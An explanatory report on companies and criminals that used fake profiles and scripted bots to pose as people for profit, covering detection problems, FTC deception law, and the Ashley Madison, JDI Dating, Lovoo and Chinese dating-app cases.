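# Social bots that posed as people for profit: the documented cases

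## What commercial impersonation bots are and how they come to light

A social bot is an account on a social network, dating site or review service that software runs, wholly or in part, and that appears to belong to a person. Since the 2000s, companies and criminals have used such accounts to sell subscriptions, products, followers and fake investments. The operator is the company or group that runs the accounts and takes the money. The target sees a persona with a name, photographs and a life story, which may be invented or copied from a real person. Operators can choose these details carefully. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed a trafficking survivor from a scam compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, whose assigned character was a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry. The character suited the scam because most men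 would not ask about her work in detail, and a woman with her own income would not seem to want theirs.

A sockpuppet is an account that an interested party controls while posing as an independent person, for example a shop owner who reviews the shop under another name. The owner may run it by hand or with software. The lie is about independence, so it can work even when readers are right that a human is posting. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on political propaganda, relies on this difference between pretending to be independent and pretending to be human. It describes verified people who post text that an AI system supplied, so the audience is misled only about where the opinions come from.

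Researchers have never agreed on what "bot" and related terms mean. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, says that "bot" has no clear definition. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) found that some scholars use "social bot" for any account run by an algorithm, while others use it only for programs that imitate people. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, would reserve "sockpuppet" for manually controlled accounts, though common usage is broader. This confusion makes statistics misleading. National Law Review's *FTC Reports to Congress on Social Media Bots and Deceptive Advertising* (2020) repeats an often-cited estimate that over 37% of internet traffic comes from bots. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that the "bots" in such figures are mostly crawlers, which index web pages for search engines and never communicate with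 people.

### From typing by hand to language models

The known operations fall into four levels of automation. At the lowest level, workers type the messages themselves. The scam compounds of Southeast Asia expanded using this method, with trafficked or coerced workers each handling dozens of conversations at once.

Scripted software is far cheaper. Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots*, wrote a Twitter bot in no more than 30 lines of code. It searched for posts on chosen topics and answered each with a stock reply. They estimated that a developer of medium experience could build it in under an hour. It also needed an account, which could be opened with a fake e-mail address and an anonymous phone number. Nobody would have taken this bot for a person, since it replied instantly, was active around the clock and could not understand what anyone wrote. A more convincing version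 needed pauses that imitated sleep and work, a believable number of posts, some irregularity, and followers, which a bot can collect by following strangers and waiting for them to follow back.

In 2017, Grimme and colleagues could not automate writing cheaply, so they had people do it and let software handle the accounts' other behaviour. In a trial with 30 accounts, the automatic detectors of the day could not reliably tell these hybrids from ordinary users. Workers assisted by software form a broad middle ground between bots and people. Some workers in scam compounds paste prepared dialogue into the chat, which makes them hard to distinguish from a script. By 2026, at least one network of dating apps had reversed the division of labour used in the 2017 trial, with a model drafting replies and paid workers tapping the one to send, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse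 of AI* (2026).

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can hold open-ended conversations. An LLM agent conducts the whole exchange without a worker reading each message before it goes out. This removes the obstacle that stopped Grimme and colleagues. As recently as 2018, Gorwa and Guilbeault wrote that typical social bots posted predetermined messages and could not take part in a conversation.

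The four arrangements may look identical to the target, but they differ in cost and in how easily anyone can detect or prosecute them. Gorwa and Guilbeault reported that even a little human activity on an account was enough to throw off the best academic detectors, and that nobody had settled how much automation turns a person's account into a bot. *Puppets or partners?* adds that current rules, including the EU's AI Act, assign liability according to whether a human or a bot acted, so an operator who combines the two can exploit the distinction.

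### How the fake accounts earn money

A dating service can fake its own members. Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, used software to contact men through invented female profiles, and the men had to pay to write back. Because the operator owns the platform in such cases, there is no separate platform with a reason to remove the fakes. Some sites charge per action instead of per month, so they profit from prolonging conversations, which they can do using people without bots. In *Inside the Matrix*, Shiel (2026) traced the profits of one such business, the Social Discovery Group, to models, influencers and engagement quotas.

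An affiliate is a marketer who earns a commission from a company for each customer they send to its site. Affiliates who use bots run them on platforms they don't own, such as dating apps. The bot only has to keep a target interested until they tap a link, so a short script is often enough.

Sellers of fake reviews and followers instead serve businesses and public figures who want to look popular. The shoppers and audiences whom the accounts deceive never deal with the operator, and the accounts seldom need to converse. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, reported to Congress in 2020 that the market for social media bots was "thriving and out in the open". It highlighted its case against Devumi, a company that sold fake followers, likes and subscribers. People do some of this work too. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe workers hired through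 gig platforms such as Fiverr to make up reviews.

Criminals steal from the target. In romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering, the operators use a persona to build an intimate relationship with the victim over weeks, then steer the victim into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues describe a platform that displays invented gains and often allows a small real withdrawal early on to win the victim's confidence. When the victim later tries to withdraw more, the operators invent fees or freeze the account. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

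How much human labour an operator puts into each target depends largely on how much money it can make from them. An operator can pay for weeks of a worker's time out of a victim's savings, but not out of the commission on one sign-up. LLM agents should weaken this link, because a long conversation costs an operator little more than a short one when no worker has to type it.

### Deception as a legal wrong

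Most of the American cases against companies rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out a three-part test for deception. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the agency judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances or, if the seller targets a particular group, a reasonable member of that group. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

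A fake dating profile meets the test fairly easily. A message from an invented woman implies that a real woman is interested, a reasonable user of a dating site would read it that way, and the belief bears directly on whether to pay for a reply. The FTC does not have to prove that any particular customer was deceived, because the question is whether the practice is likely to mislead. The 1983 letter also weakens two defences a dating site might try. A disclaimer in the fine print may not correct a false impression, and a seller who uses deception to make first contact with a buyer may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

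Three outcomes look alike in news reports and mean different things:

- Redress is money that a company pays back to the customers it deceived. After an administrative case, the FTC (2025) explains in a memo on its powers, it must go to a federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.
- A civil penalty punishes the company, and the money does not go to its customers. Deceiving people for the first time does not usually trigger one. The FTC can seek a penalty when a company breaks an earlier order, or knowingly breaks a specific rule, and the maximum under the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) is $53,088 per violation. The rules that carry penalties, as National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) sets out, include one on reviews and testimonials, and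 a statute on online subscriptions carries them too.
- A settlement without admission is a bargain. The company signs a consent agreement, gives up its right to appeal and accepts an order, but does not admit liability. No judge has then weighed the allegations at trial. The order still has teeth, because breaking it later exposes the company to civil penalties.

For years the FTC used a shorter route to refunds, asking federal courts for money along with an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) does not allow courts to award money. A small payment after that year may therefore reflect the agency's narrower powers as much as the seriousness of the deception.

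### Who finds out, and what they miss

The public record contains only operations that somebody caught. Gressel and colleagues estimate that fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting perpetrators are ever caught. Those who are caught are unlikely to be typical, because a registered company with American customers is easier to pursue than a gang in a walled compound, and a clumsy script is easier to notice than a careful one. The cases show what some operators have done but not how common the practice is, and they probably make it look cruder than it is.

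Leaked data give the closest view of how an operator works, as when hackers published Ashley Madison's internal files in 2015. But a leak covers one company at one moment, thieves choose what to release, and outsiders have to guess what a column in a database meant. Journalists and former insiders can explain what the data mean. Women on four continents told Shiel's organisation, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, that the Social Discovery Group's sites had left them broke and heartbroken. Such witnesses know pay, targets and methods first-hand, though usually only in their own part of the business.

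Regulators can compel a company to produce documents, and their complaints often quote internal records otherwise unavailable to outsiders. But a complaint is only an accusation, which the FTC may file when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and the allegations in most cases that settle are never tested further. The FTC's investigations are generally non-public until it files, so the public usually never learns of an inquiry that it drops. Legislators can publish more freely. Greig (2026), in *Congressional probe faults Match Group*, reported that a year-long inquiry by Congress's Joint Economic Committee found that nearly 1.5 million scammers and other bad actors matched with legitimate users of Tinder and Hinge in the first nine months of 2025. That figure counts people and software together, so it is a poor guide to the number of bots.

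Police and prosecutors can search premises and examine seized phones and bank records. They tend to announce results on the day of a raid, before any court has tested their account, and they can investigate only where the authorities cooperate. Gressel and colleagues found that compound managers arranged protection from local officials.

Platforms can count fake accounts across their whole user base. Meta (2026) took action against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, while its estimate of the fake share of daily active people rose only from about 4% to about 5%. Removal totals are therefore not a reliable measure of how many fakes remain. According to Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026), the company found 99.90% of the removed accounts before any user reported them, but that percentage leaves out fakes that neither Meta nor its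 users noticed. Meta also uses its own method to estimate prevalence, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that later reports would use AI tools to measure it, so a jump between reports may come from the new measurement.

AI companies have recently added another source of cases, threat reports describing customers they caught misusing their models. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. A provider also sees only the traffic through its own models. In the dating-app network, neither the charging nor the deception was visible in any single conversation.

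### Why detectors flag so many real people

Academic researchers have mostly tried to measure bots from outside, with software that scores accounts for bot-like traits. They judge such a detector by its recall, the share of fake accounts it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake. When bots are rare among all accounts (a low base rate), a detector can have high recall but low precision.

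Take 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are bots. The detector catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the real users.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Real users | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| All accounts | 1,000,000 | 59,000 |

Recall is 95%, which sounds excellent. Precision is 9,500 out of 59,000, or about 16%, so roughly five of every six flagged accounts belong to real people. In general,

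precision = (bot share × recall) ÷ (bot share × recall + real share × false-flag rate).

If 5% of accounts were fake, which is close to Meta's estimate for Facebook, exactly half of the accounts the same detector flagged would be fake. If 1% were fake, the detector would have to wrongly flag just under 1% of real users, instead of 5%, to do as well.

Many published studies have relied on Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts for bot-like behaviour. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected its scores over three months for 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or humans. The scores were imprecise, especially for languages other than English. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies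 had counted as social bots and found no bots among them. They examined research on political manipulation, so their result does not show how many commercial bots there were, but it is a strong reason to distrust any count based on scores alone.

Better training data would help, but researchers usually get it by asking people to label accounts, and Gorwa and Guilbeault note that people are not good at recognising bots. Nearly all the academic work they surveyed also concerned Twitter, because Twitter let outsiders collect posts in bulk. Outsiders cannot collect private messages on a dating site that way. Platforms also keep the more telling signs, such as IP addresses, sign-in e-mails and browser fingerprints, to themselves.

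## Ashley Madison's automated female profiles

Ashley Madison is one of the few dating sites whose private records outsiders have read. Avid Life Media, a Toronto company that later renamed itself ruby, ran the site, which let women write to men for free but charged men to write to women. In August 2015, hackers calling themselves the Impact Team published the company's customer records, emails and source code. Annalee Newitz, a journalist at the technology site Gizmodo, searched the files with help from volunteer programmers. Most of what the public knows about the bots comes from Newitz's articles and the government case that followed.

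### From fake profile to payment

The company's developers created their first fake female profile in early 2002, the year the site opened. According to Newitz, quoted on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), the account was nicknamed Sensuous Kitten and was the tenth member in the database. Its profile said she was having trouble with her computer and asked men to send her a message.

Ten years later Avid Life was producing such personas in bulk. Managers called them "angels", and engineers called the accounts "hosts". In Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, Newitz published emails in which staff planned the work. One, from July 2013, listed 500 finished angels for India and set deadlines for the Netherlands, Portugal and Hong Kong, some tied to the start of a media tour. Another contained instructions for a profile builder, who was not to reuse a photograph in a second state because members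 travel and might spot the duplicate. The builder was also to include a little personal text in most profiles and to state an ethnicity, since a row of profiles that all left it out would look suspicious. Chief executive Noel Biderman had wanted software to do this job, but in June 2013 he complained that the attempt had cost more and produced worse profiles than hiring people to write them.

Staff also recycled real women's accounts with a program called the "fraud-to-engager tool". According to Uproxx's *Ashley Madison's Army Of Fembots Pulled In 80 Percent Of New Business*, it generated profiles from the text and photographs of inactive accounts. For the launch in Japan, an executive took more than 10,000 lines of text from English-language profiles and hired translators. He did not tell them what the text was for, but wrote that most of them worked it out.

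A host account did nothing until a program the company called an "engager" took it over. The engager logged in as the invented woman and contacted "guests", the company's term for men who had joined but not paid. Newitz read the program's source code for Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots* and found comments its developers had left. One wrote that the program randomised start times so that engagers "don't all pop up at the same time". Another wanted a chat engager in every state that had male guests. The operation covered roughly 50 countries and 31 languages. The developers also had to exempt the engagers from Avid Life's own spam sweeps, which would otherwise have removed them.

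The chat program chose its opening message from a list of 29, including "hi", "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". Several entries appeared more than once, probably to make the program pick them more often. If the man answered, the engager could send a longer line, such as one describing the woman as "sexy, discreet, and always up for kinky chat". Newitz found little else in the code, and could not tell whether the bots were that limited or whether more phrases were stored elsewhere.

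A guest could see that a woman had written to him, but he then had to buy credits to read the message or reply. *Artificial eLife Forms* (Clarke, 2015) preserves a passage of the site's terms that described this stage as a taste of the communications a guest could expect as a member. Salon's *Ashley Madison's fembot fantasy* (2015) quotes Newitz's price of $60 to $290 for a package, with each further message costing more credits. Newitz tested the process with a fake male account and soon received automated emails from women who had supposedly "indicated" an interest in someone like him. A man who clicked to reply to such an email was sent to a payment page.

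The engager stopped messaging a man once he had paid. Haze Deng, a company analyst, wrote in an internal email that bots never answered a paying member's messages. The software therefore never had to hold a conversation, unlike the AI personas on a network of dating apps in 2026. A short greeting was enough because the man's own hopes led him to pay, and the silence afterwards looked like an ordinary rejection.

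The site also sold a "guaranteed affair" for $250, and Newitz found a separate bot service in the code that seemed to serve only the men who bought it. The bot apparently chatted with the man, urged him to buy more credits and then passed him to an "affiliate". Newitz guessed that the affiliate was an outside company that supplied a real person, or perhaps an escort service, but nobody has confirmed either guess.

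### The first reading of the data was wrong

In a first article on 26 August 2015, Newitz estimated that only about 12,000 of the 5.5 million female profiles in the leaked member database belonged to real women who used the site. This was a much stronger claim than the evidence supported. Reisinger (2015) reported in *Ashley Madison and women* that the article had drawn nearly two million page views within a week and that the comedian Bill Maher had joked about its statistics on television.

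The estimate depended on the meaning of three columns in the database. Judging by their names, they seemed to record when a member had last checked messages, replied to one or used the chat. About 20 million men had a date in the column for messages, compared with roughly 1,500 women. Newitz and two analysts concluded that almost no women were using the site.

Two people who had read the source code, the programmer Jake Perkowski and a commenter who used the name Mr. Falcon, then told Newitz that the columns instead recorded the date when a bot, or engager, had last written to each member. Women's rows were nearly empty because the engagers ignored women. Newitz also learned from the code that the full database had about 550 tables, of which the hackers had released only four in the dump behind the first article. Those four did not include the tables in which Avid Life logged messages between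 people.

On 31 August Newitz published the correction, acknowledging that the released data held no record of human activity. The data therefore can't show how many women were active, but they do include good figures for bots. A column named "ishost" marked 70,572 accounts that engagers could use, 70,529 of them female and 43 male. Tens of thousands of these accounts had internet addresses suggesting they were created at the company's office. Of about 31 million men in the database, 20 million had received mail from a bot and about 11 million had received a chat message from one.

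These last two numbers count men, but many retellings present them as counts of messages or contacts. Each column stored only the most recent contact, so a man who had received a hundred messages appears once, and the total number of messages must be far higher than 20 million. Newitz found that for many members the code could produce a new contact every few minutes. Uproxx wrote that the bots had sent over 20 million messages, and a class-action complaint quoted by Courthouse News alleged that they had contacted male users more than 20 million times. Even Newitz, in a later column reposted as Kowatek's *What everyone gets wrong about the 2015 Ashley Madison scandal*, described the 11 million as "interactions".

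Avid Life replied to the first article on the day Newitz corrected it. The company correctly said that a reporter had made wrong assumptions about what the fields meant. It added that in the previous week women had sent more than 2.8 million messages on the site and nearly 88,000 women had joined. For the first half of 2015, it reported 1.2 men who paid to write to women for every woman who actively used her account.

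This ratio leaves out the men who used the site without paying, who were the large majority, so it is not the ratio of men to women. In the United States alone the company had nearly 16 million male profiles, while about 1.4 million people had ever paid. The 2.8 million messages are also hard to interpret, because engagers were still running in some countries in August 2015. If the company counted their messages as women's, the figure is not evidence of real women on the site.

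Real women did use the site. Several dozen women and men wrote to Newitz about their experiences, and many of the women said they had enjoyed using it for years. The database also contained more than 770,000 accounts of women seeking women, none of which was a host. Newitz later reported that managers had aimed for nine men to each woman but probably had about 5% women. In 2016 the company's new management gave a ratio of five men to one woman. This is roughly the ratio of male to female profiles in the US records, which suggests that the company was counting sign-ups. Many people who sign up for a dating site never return, and the number of women who were active at any time remains unknown.

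### What the bots were worth

According to the emails Newitz read, the company's own analysts found that 80% of first purchases on the site involved a bot. Uproxx reports that in 59% of cases a man bought credits after a bot had contacted him, and in another 21% he bought them to write to a fake profile. Only 19% of paying men had joined after contact with a real woman.

Engagers contacted most men on the site, so some of those who paid after hearing from a bot would have paid anyway, and the 80% overstates the share of sales that depended on the bots. A better test came from Canada, where Avid Life switched the engagers off in early 2011 and on again 14 months later. Gizmodo's *One Chart That Shows How Much Money Ashley Madison Made Using Bots* reproduced a graph from an April 2012 email thread between Biderman and the chief operating officer, Rizwan Jiwan. Canadian revenue and the share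 of guests who became customers both fell sharply after the switch-off. When the engagers returned, revenue rose from roughly $60,000 a month to $110,500.

On those numbers, the bots accounted for a little under half of Canadian revenue. The test has weaknesses, since it covers one country, has no comparison group and, given the date of the emails, can include only a month or two after the engagers came back. But revenue moved in the expected direction both times, and executives were discussing the graph among themselves, so they had no reason to exaggerate the bots' value for the public. *The rise of speculative devices* (Light, 2016), an academic study of the site, treats the bots as devices that a company puts in place on a guess that they will bring in business, though by 2012 Avid Life had evidence that they did.

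Customers kept losing money after the first purchase. Deng calculated that a man with credits wrote to 16 to 18 women on average, and that each recipient had about a 35% chance of being an engager. The man would therefore have spent credits on about six messages to accounts that never replied. Deng conceded the ratio was "not so good" but argued it was reasonable, because a silent bot could not string the man along indefinitely.

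### What complaints had achieved before the hack

Customers had noticed the bots for years. Salon retells the story of a man in Orange County, California, who became suspicious because women who had never looked at his profile kept asking whether he was online. He experimented on the site and then complained to the state's attorney general, whose office wrote to Avid Life for an explanation. Reed (2015), in *How Ashley Madison conned users into paying to flirt with fembots*, reports that the company blamed "criminal elements" for the fake profiles and offered refunds to users who had paid to flirt with them. Newitz found no sign that the state's inquiry stopped the engagers, and California was not among the states that later took part in the settlement.

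The complaints led Biderman and several lawyers to discuss by email how to disclose the bot accounts without admitting wrongdoing. The resulting disclosure appeared in the terms of service. The version that Clarke copied warned guests that some profiles might be fictitious and that their messages were computer generated. It listed "entertainment" as one purpose of the profiles and said they were "NOT conspicuously identified as such". It also said that the profiles were not based on any real person, which was false if the company built them from former members' accounts. Avid Life later withdrew this disclosure.

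Individual customers had a strong reason to keep quiet. Morris (2016), in *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters, Then Threatened to Expose Them*, cites a CNN Money report that the company told customers who disputed a charge that it would mail records of their activity to their homes. For a married man, this was close to blackmail. One customer in that report had asked for a refund because the women writing to him were bots.

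It took a crime to expose the system, because no regulator, researcher or detection tool had established that the company itself ran the bots. A customer looking at a single profile could not tell. Suspicious users could point to odd patterns, but Avid Life could blame unknown fraudsters until the emails and source code showed that the company was responsible. In July 2016 the company's new managers acknowledged the bots, after the accounting firm Ernst & Young had examined the records. Digital Trends quotes the new president, James Millership, as saying that he understood bots to be "widespread in the industry".

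### The case brought by the FTC and the states

The FTC sued ruby in December 2016, together with 13 states and the District of Columbia, and settled the same day. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) has five counts, only one of which concerns the fake women. The others deal with the company's poor security, a seal for a "Trusted Security Award" that no organisation had given it, and a $19 "Full Delete" service that left customers' data on its systems for up to a year. The breach, which had exposed about 36 million accounts, dominated both the case and the news coverage.

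In the count on profiles, the FTC alleged that the site implied that messages came from real women interested in the men receiving them. A new member's welcome screen promised thousands of women in his city. When he clicked on it, engager profiles appeared in his search results, and the company then sent him winks and stock messages. The FTC alleged that staff made these profiles from the details and photographs of members inactive for at least a year, and that consumers could not tell them from real ones.

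The FTC counted 28,417 engager profiles on the site in 2014, of which all but three, or 28,414, were female. *One Less (Regulator) Affair for AshleyMadison.com*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, gives the figure as 24,414, which is almost certainly a typing error because only one digit differs. The leaked database contains 70,572 host accounts, far more than the FTC counted. It may include accounts that the company had retired before 2014, but neither the FTC nor Newitz has reconciled the two totals.

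The sources also disagree about when the engagers stopped:

- The FTC alleged that the company used engager profiles until August 2014, but it limited the deception count to the period before April 2013, when it said men were still buying memberships in order to write to them. It gave no reason for the earlier date.
- The company put the end at 2014 in the United States, Canada and Australia, and at 2015 elsewhere.
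- Ernst & Young found that some paying users in the United States were still hearing from bots until late 2015, as IBTimes UK's *Ashley Madison parent company Avid Life Media facing 'fembot' investigation* reported from a document that Reuters had seen.

If Ernst & Young was right, the bots reached some Americans, including paying customers as well as guests, for more than a year after the end date in the FTC's account. Whichever date is correct, the company had withdrawn most of its American bots before the hack.

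Ashley Madison's owner, ruby, paid $1,657,000 to settle the case, less than a tenth of the $17.5 million that news reports often cite. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) set a federal judgment of $8.75 million, of which the company had to pay $828,500. The states received the same amount. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Owner of Ashley Madison Enters Settlement*, the authorities suspended the rest because the company's financial documents showed it could not pay more. If a court finds that ruby misstated its finances, the full federal judgment falls due.

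The payment equals about $1.18 for each of the 1.4 million Americans who had bought something on the site. The order allowed the FTC to use its share for redress, with any remainder going to the Treasury. However, Subscription Insider's *Owner of Ashley Madison Adultery Site to Pay $1.7 Million Settlement* cites a New York Times report that customers would receive nothing because the sum was so small. The FTC obtained the judgment under Section 13(b), which it can no longer use to obtain refunds because of a 2021 Supreme Court ruling.

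Ruby neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bars the company from misleading American users about its use of engager profiles, whether it created the profiles they see, or the number of real women on its sites. It does not ban engager profiles outright, so the company could in principle run them if it told users plainly what they were. Ruby must notify the FTC of changes in its corporate structure for 20 years. The legal theory was not new, since the FTC had obtained a settlement over computer-generated profiles from the British company JDI Dating in 2014.

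### The private lawsuits

Customers sued as well, mostly over the theft of their data. Christopher Russell, a Maryland bar owner who had joined the site during his divorce, filed the first class action about the bots. According to *Scammers and Spammers* (Kushner, 2016), he received messages from apparently eager women but heard nothing more once he had paid. Top Class Actions, a news site that follows such suits, reported that he had spent $100 on credits and that his claim relied on Newitz's analysis of the source code. In a separate class action, a customer named Poyet argued that men like him had paid to talk to robots more often than to real women.

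Neither claim led to a ruling on the bots that would guide later cases. In July 2017 ruby agreed to pay $11.2 million to settle about two dozen lawsuits over the breach, according to a Wikipedia article copied on doc.surf. That is nearly seven times what the regulators collected, but it is a poor measure of the harm the engagers did to their targets. The suits concerned the breach, and customers whose names the hackers had published could claim harm that had nothing to do with bots.

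## Other dating companies taken to court over fake members

The FTC brought its first case against an online dating service in October 2014, two years before the Ashley Madison settlement. It sued the English company JDI Dating and William Mark Thomas, who together operated 18 sites with names such as cupidswand.com, flirtcrowd.com and findmelove.com. The sum at stake was small, but the order that ended the case describes in detail how a dating site would have to disclose its own bots. Prosecutors in Dresden, police in Guangdong and the FTC, in a Texas court, later pursued other dating businesses, with very different results.

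### JDI Dating and a label nobody understood

People who set up a free profile on a JDI site immediately began to receive messages from people who seemed to live nearby. Some were "winks", email notices that another member was interested. According to the FTC (2014), the messages almost always came from "Virtual Cupids", computer-generated profiles with photographs and personal details that closely imitated real members. Replying required a subscription, which cost $10 to $30 a month. The FTC's business blog described one of the senders, HeidiHi from Arlington Heights, as "easygoing" and a fan of sporting events.

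The software behind HeidiHi was even simpler than Ashley Madison's. According to the FTC's complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *Feds Settle with Dating Websites over 'Virtual Cupids'*, it sent messages at fixed intervals counted from the day the customer enrolled. Such a program does not have to react to anything the customer does.

JDI marked each Virtual Cupid's profile with a small "v" inside a larger "C" in the top right corner. Customers were unlikely to notice such a small mark, and those who did had no reason to know what it meant. The only explanation was in the terms and conditions, which customers did not have to open before enrolling and which described the scheme as "an effort to promote broader user, member and/or subscriber activity". ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles* reports the suit's claim that in many instances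 customers could not see the logo until they had paid for a membership.

Under the FTC's general test, deception depends on what a reasonable customer would believe when deciding to pay, and JDI's label did not change that belief. The FTC's order with the company requires an online disclosure to be unavoidable and in understandable language. Its size, contrast, position and time on the screen must let an ordinary consumer "notice, read, and comprehend it", and nothing else in the message may contradict it. JDI must also disclose, before a customer agrees to enrol, that some messages will come from computer-generated profiles. A "VC" in a corner fails this standard, and so does a paragraph in the terms and conditions, which a customer can easily avoid reading.

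Truth in Advertising pointed out that the order does not ban the Virtual Cupids. The winks do not deceive customers who know they are automatic. But they sold subscriptions because customers thought a real person had sent them, so an honest label would probably have removed most of their value to JDI. It is unclear whether the company ever sent winks that were labeled as automatic.

JDI and Thomas had to pay $616,165, which their lawyers already held in escrow. The FTC could therefore collect the whole judgment, whereas it suspended most of the one against Ashley Madison's owner. Both orders let the FTC use the money for redress. JDI's lawyer, Lawrence Walters, told the National Law Journal that the company had not admitted any wrongdoing.

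Half of the case concerned billing. JDI renewed subscriptions automatically unless the customer cancelled at least 48 hours before the end of the term, a rule it mentioned only in the terms and conditions. The FTC alleged that JDI often ignored requests to cancel or kept billing people after agreeing to stop. These charges fell under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), the US statute on online subscriptions, as well as the FTC Act. The distinction matters more now than it did in 2014, because the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling removed the FTC's quickest way to get refunds for deception but left the separate one under ROSCA. If a dating site uses bots and also breaks the subscription rules, the FTC can now get refunds more easily for the subscription violations.

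### Lovoo and the sale of anonymous compliments

In September 2015, the German computer magazine c't accused Lovoo, a dating app from Dresden with about 36 million users in 17 countries, of running fake female profiles. An anonymous source had given the magazine about 50 gigabytes of inboxes, screenshots and source code. Members could give one another a positive rating, called a vote, so the alleged bots could attract men without writing anything. Gizmodo's *Popular German Dating Site LOVOO May Use Fembots to Lure Men* explains that a man learned when somebody had voted for him, but had to pay between a few cents and several euros to find out who.

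In the leaked emails, executives called the programme "do good" and the fake women "promoters", often with an insult attached. A data scientist estimated that every 1,000 votes brought in €75. Other staff discussed whether each promoter could cast hundreds of votes a day, and perhaps chat as well. They also discussed a user who had spent almost €1,000 in one month on ten different promoters. Global Dating Insights' *LOVOO Accused Of Using Fake Profiles To Entice Users To Paid Features* (2015) gives the magazine's estimate of the total, around €5,000 a day or €1.8 million a year. At €75 per 1,000 votes, that would take about 67,000 votes a day, or one for every 540 users, which is few enough to make the estimate at least plausible.

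c't's own lawyers warned that the files could be forgeries. The magazine's editor, John Endres, replied that it had found no sign of tampering. Reporters also opened accounts on the app and received votes from profiles like those described in the emails, which had a few attractive photographs and little text, and did not respond to anyone who contacted them. Lovoo denied everything. It said that the emails, if they were real, concerned its work against spam, which the magazine had misunderstood, and that c't had turned down an invitation to meet its technicians.

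The reporters' test could show that such profiles existed but not who controlled them. Spammers also set up sparse profiles of attractive women, but they want users to leave for another site, and these profiles did not reply when users wrote to them. Their votes made money only through the fee for revealing the voter, which went to Lovoo. This is a fairly strong reason to doubt the company's explanation, though no court ever had to consider it.

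On 8 June 2016, about 200 police officers and prosecutors searched 16 homes and offices and arrested two people, according to *Festnahmen und Durchsuchungen bei "Kennlern-Agentur"* (2016), an announcement by Saxony's state criminal police (Landeskriminalamt Sachsen). The announcement did not name the company, but The Local's *Police raid premises of popular Berlin dating app* (2016) linked the raids to Lovoo. Prosecutors suspected three managing directors and nine employees of commercial fraud. They alleged that the company had set up fake profiles, mostly to deceive men, so that users would pay for features while trying to contact invented people.

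The police did not mention software in their announcement. An allegation of fraud depends on a false impression that costs somebody money, and it matters little whether a program or an employee creates it. The police also stressed that they did not intend to shut down the app, which kept operating.

The two managing directors, Benjamin Bak and Alexander Friede, spent only a short time in custody. In the week after the raid, Lovoo announced that the arrest warrants had been revoked, according to Global Dating Insights' *LOVOO Confirms Arrest Warrants For Managing Directors Have Been Revoked*. Bak resigned later that month. The case ended about four months after the raid with a payment of €1.2 million, Edmunds reported in *LOVOO Pay €1.2m Fine To End Legal Proceedings Following Police Raid*.

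Edmunds calls this a fine that the company agreed to pay, but he also cites a statement by Lovoo that the accused had agreed to pay it. The outcome resembles a procedure in which German prosecutors may drop a case in return for a payment, often to charity, without a finding of guilt. Lovoo said that a large part of the money would go to non-profit organisations in Saxony. Edmunds mentions no refunds for customers. The anonymous source had accused the company of using fake profiles in 2013 and 2014. At the rate c't estimated, they would have brought in €3.6 million over two years, three times the payment.

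Lovoo promised new identity checks, internal security rules for its staff and a quarterly report on fakes and spam. Ten years later, LOVOO (2026) was still publishing reports on how it moderates profiles and chats, now using an EU-prescribed template. These reports help readers judge how a company deals with other people's fakes, but they would not reveal profiles that the company ran itself. Complaints about invented members in Germany also continued after the case. In a study of dating portals, the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2020), listed fictitious profiles among the problems that customers brought to its advice centres, alongside unclear contract terms and costs.

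### The Chinese chat apps

In August 2017, police in Guangdong began investigating an app that charged people to watch pornographic videos that did not exist. The investigation led them to a group of dating apps, and in January 2018 they announced that they had broken up 21 companies and arrested more than 600 suspects across 13 provinces.

The police said the companies did not have enough women to answer users promptly, so they had technicians write programs that posed as women (Sophos News, *Beautiful webchat honeys turn out to be fembots*, 2018). The programs sent preset greetings to newly registered men, answered them automatically and asked for gifts. To keep chatting, users had to buy a membership costing 200 yuan, then about $31. A newspaper account, *Chinese dating apps shut after 'sexy girl' chats*, called the software artificial intelligence, but the preset greetings were much closer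 to Ashley Madison's list of openers.

The reports disagree about the scale:

- **The sum.** Sophos News has the police freezing 100 billion yuan, which it converts to $154 million. The conversion fits 1 billion, the figure in the other reports, and those describe it as the money taken from victims, not the money frozen.
- **The victims.** Allen, in *Chinese dating apps closed after women revealed to be robots*, reports tens of thousands. According to *Chinese dating apps shut after ‘sexy girl’ chats*, there were hundreds of thousands, but the same article has a single app, Moucheng, taking 340 million yuan from more than a million users.

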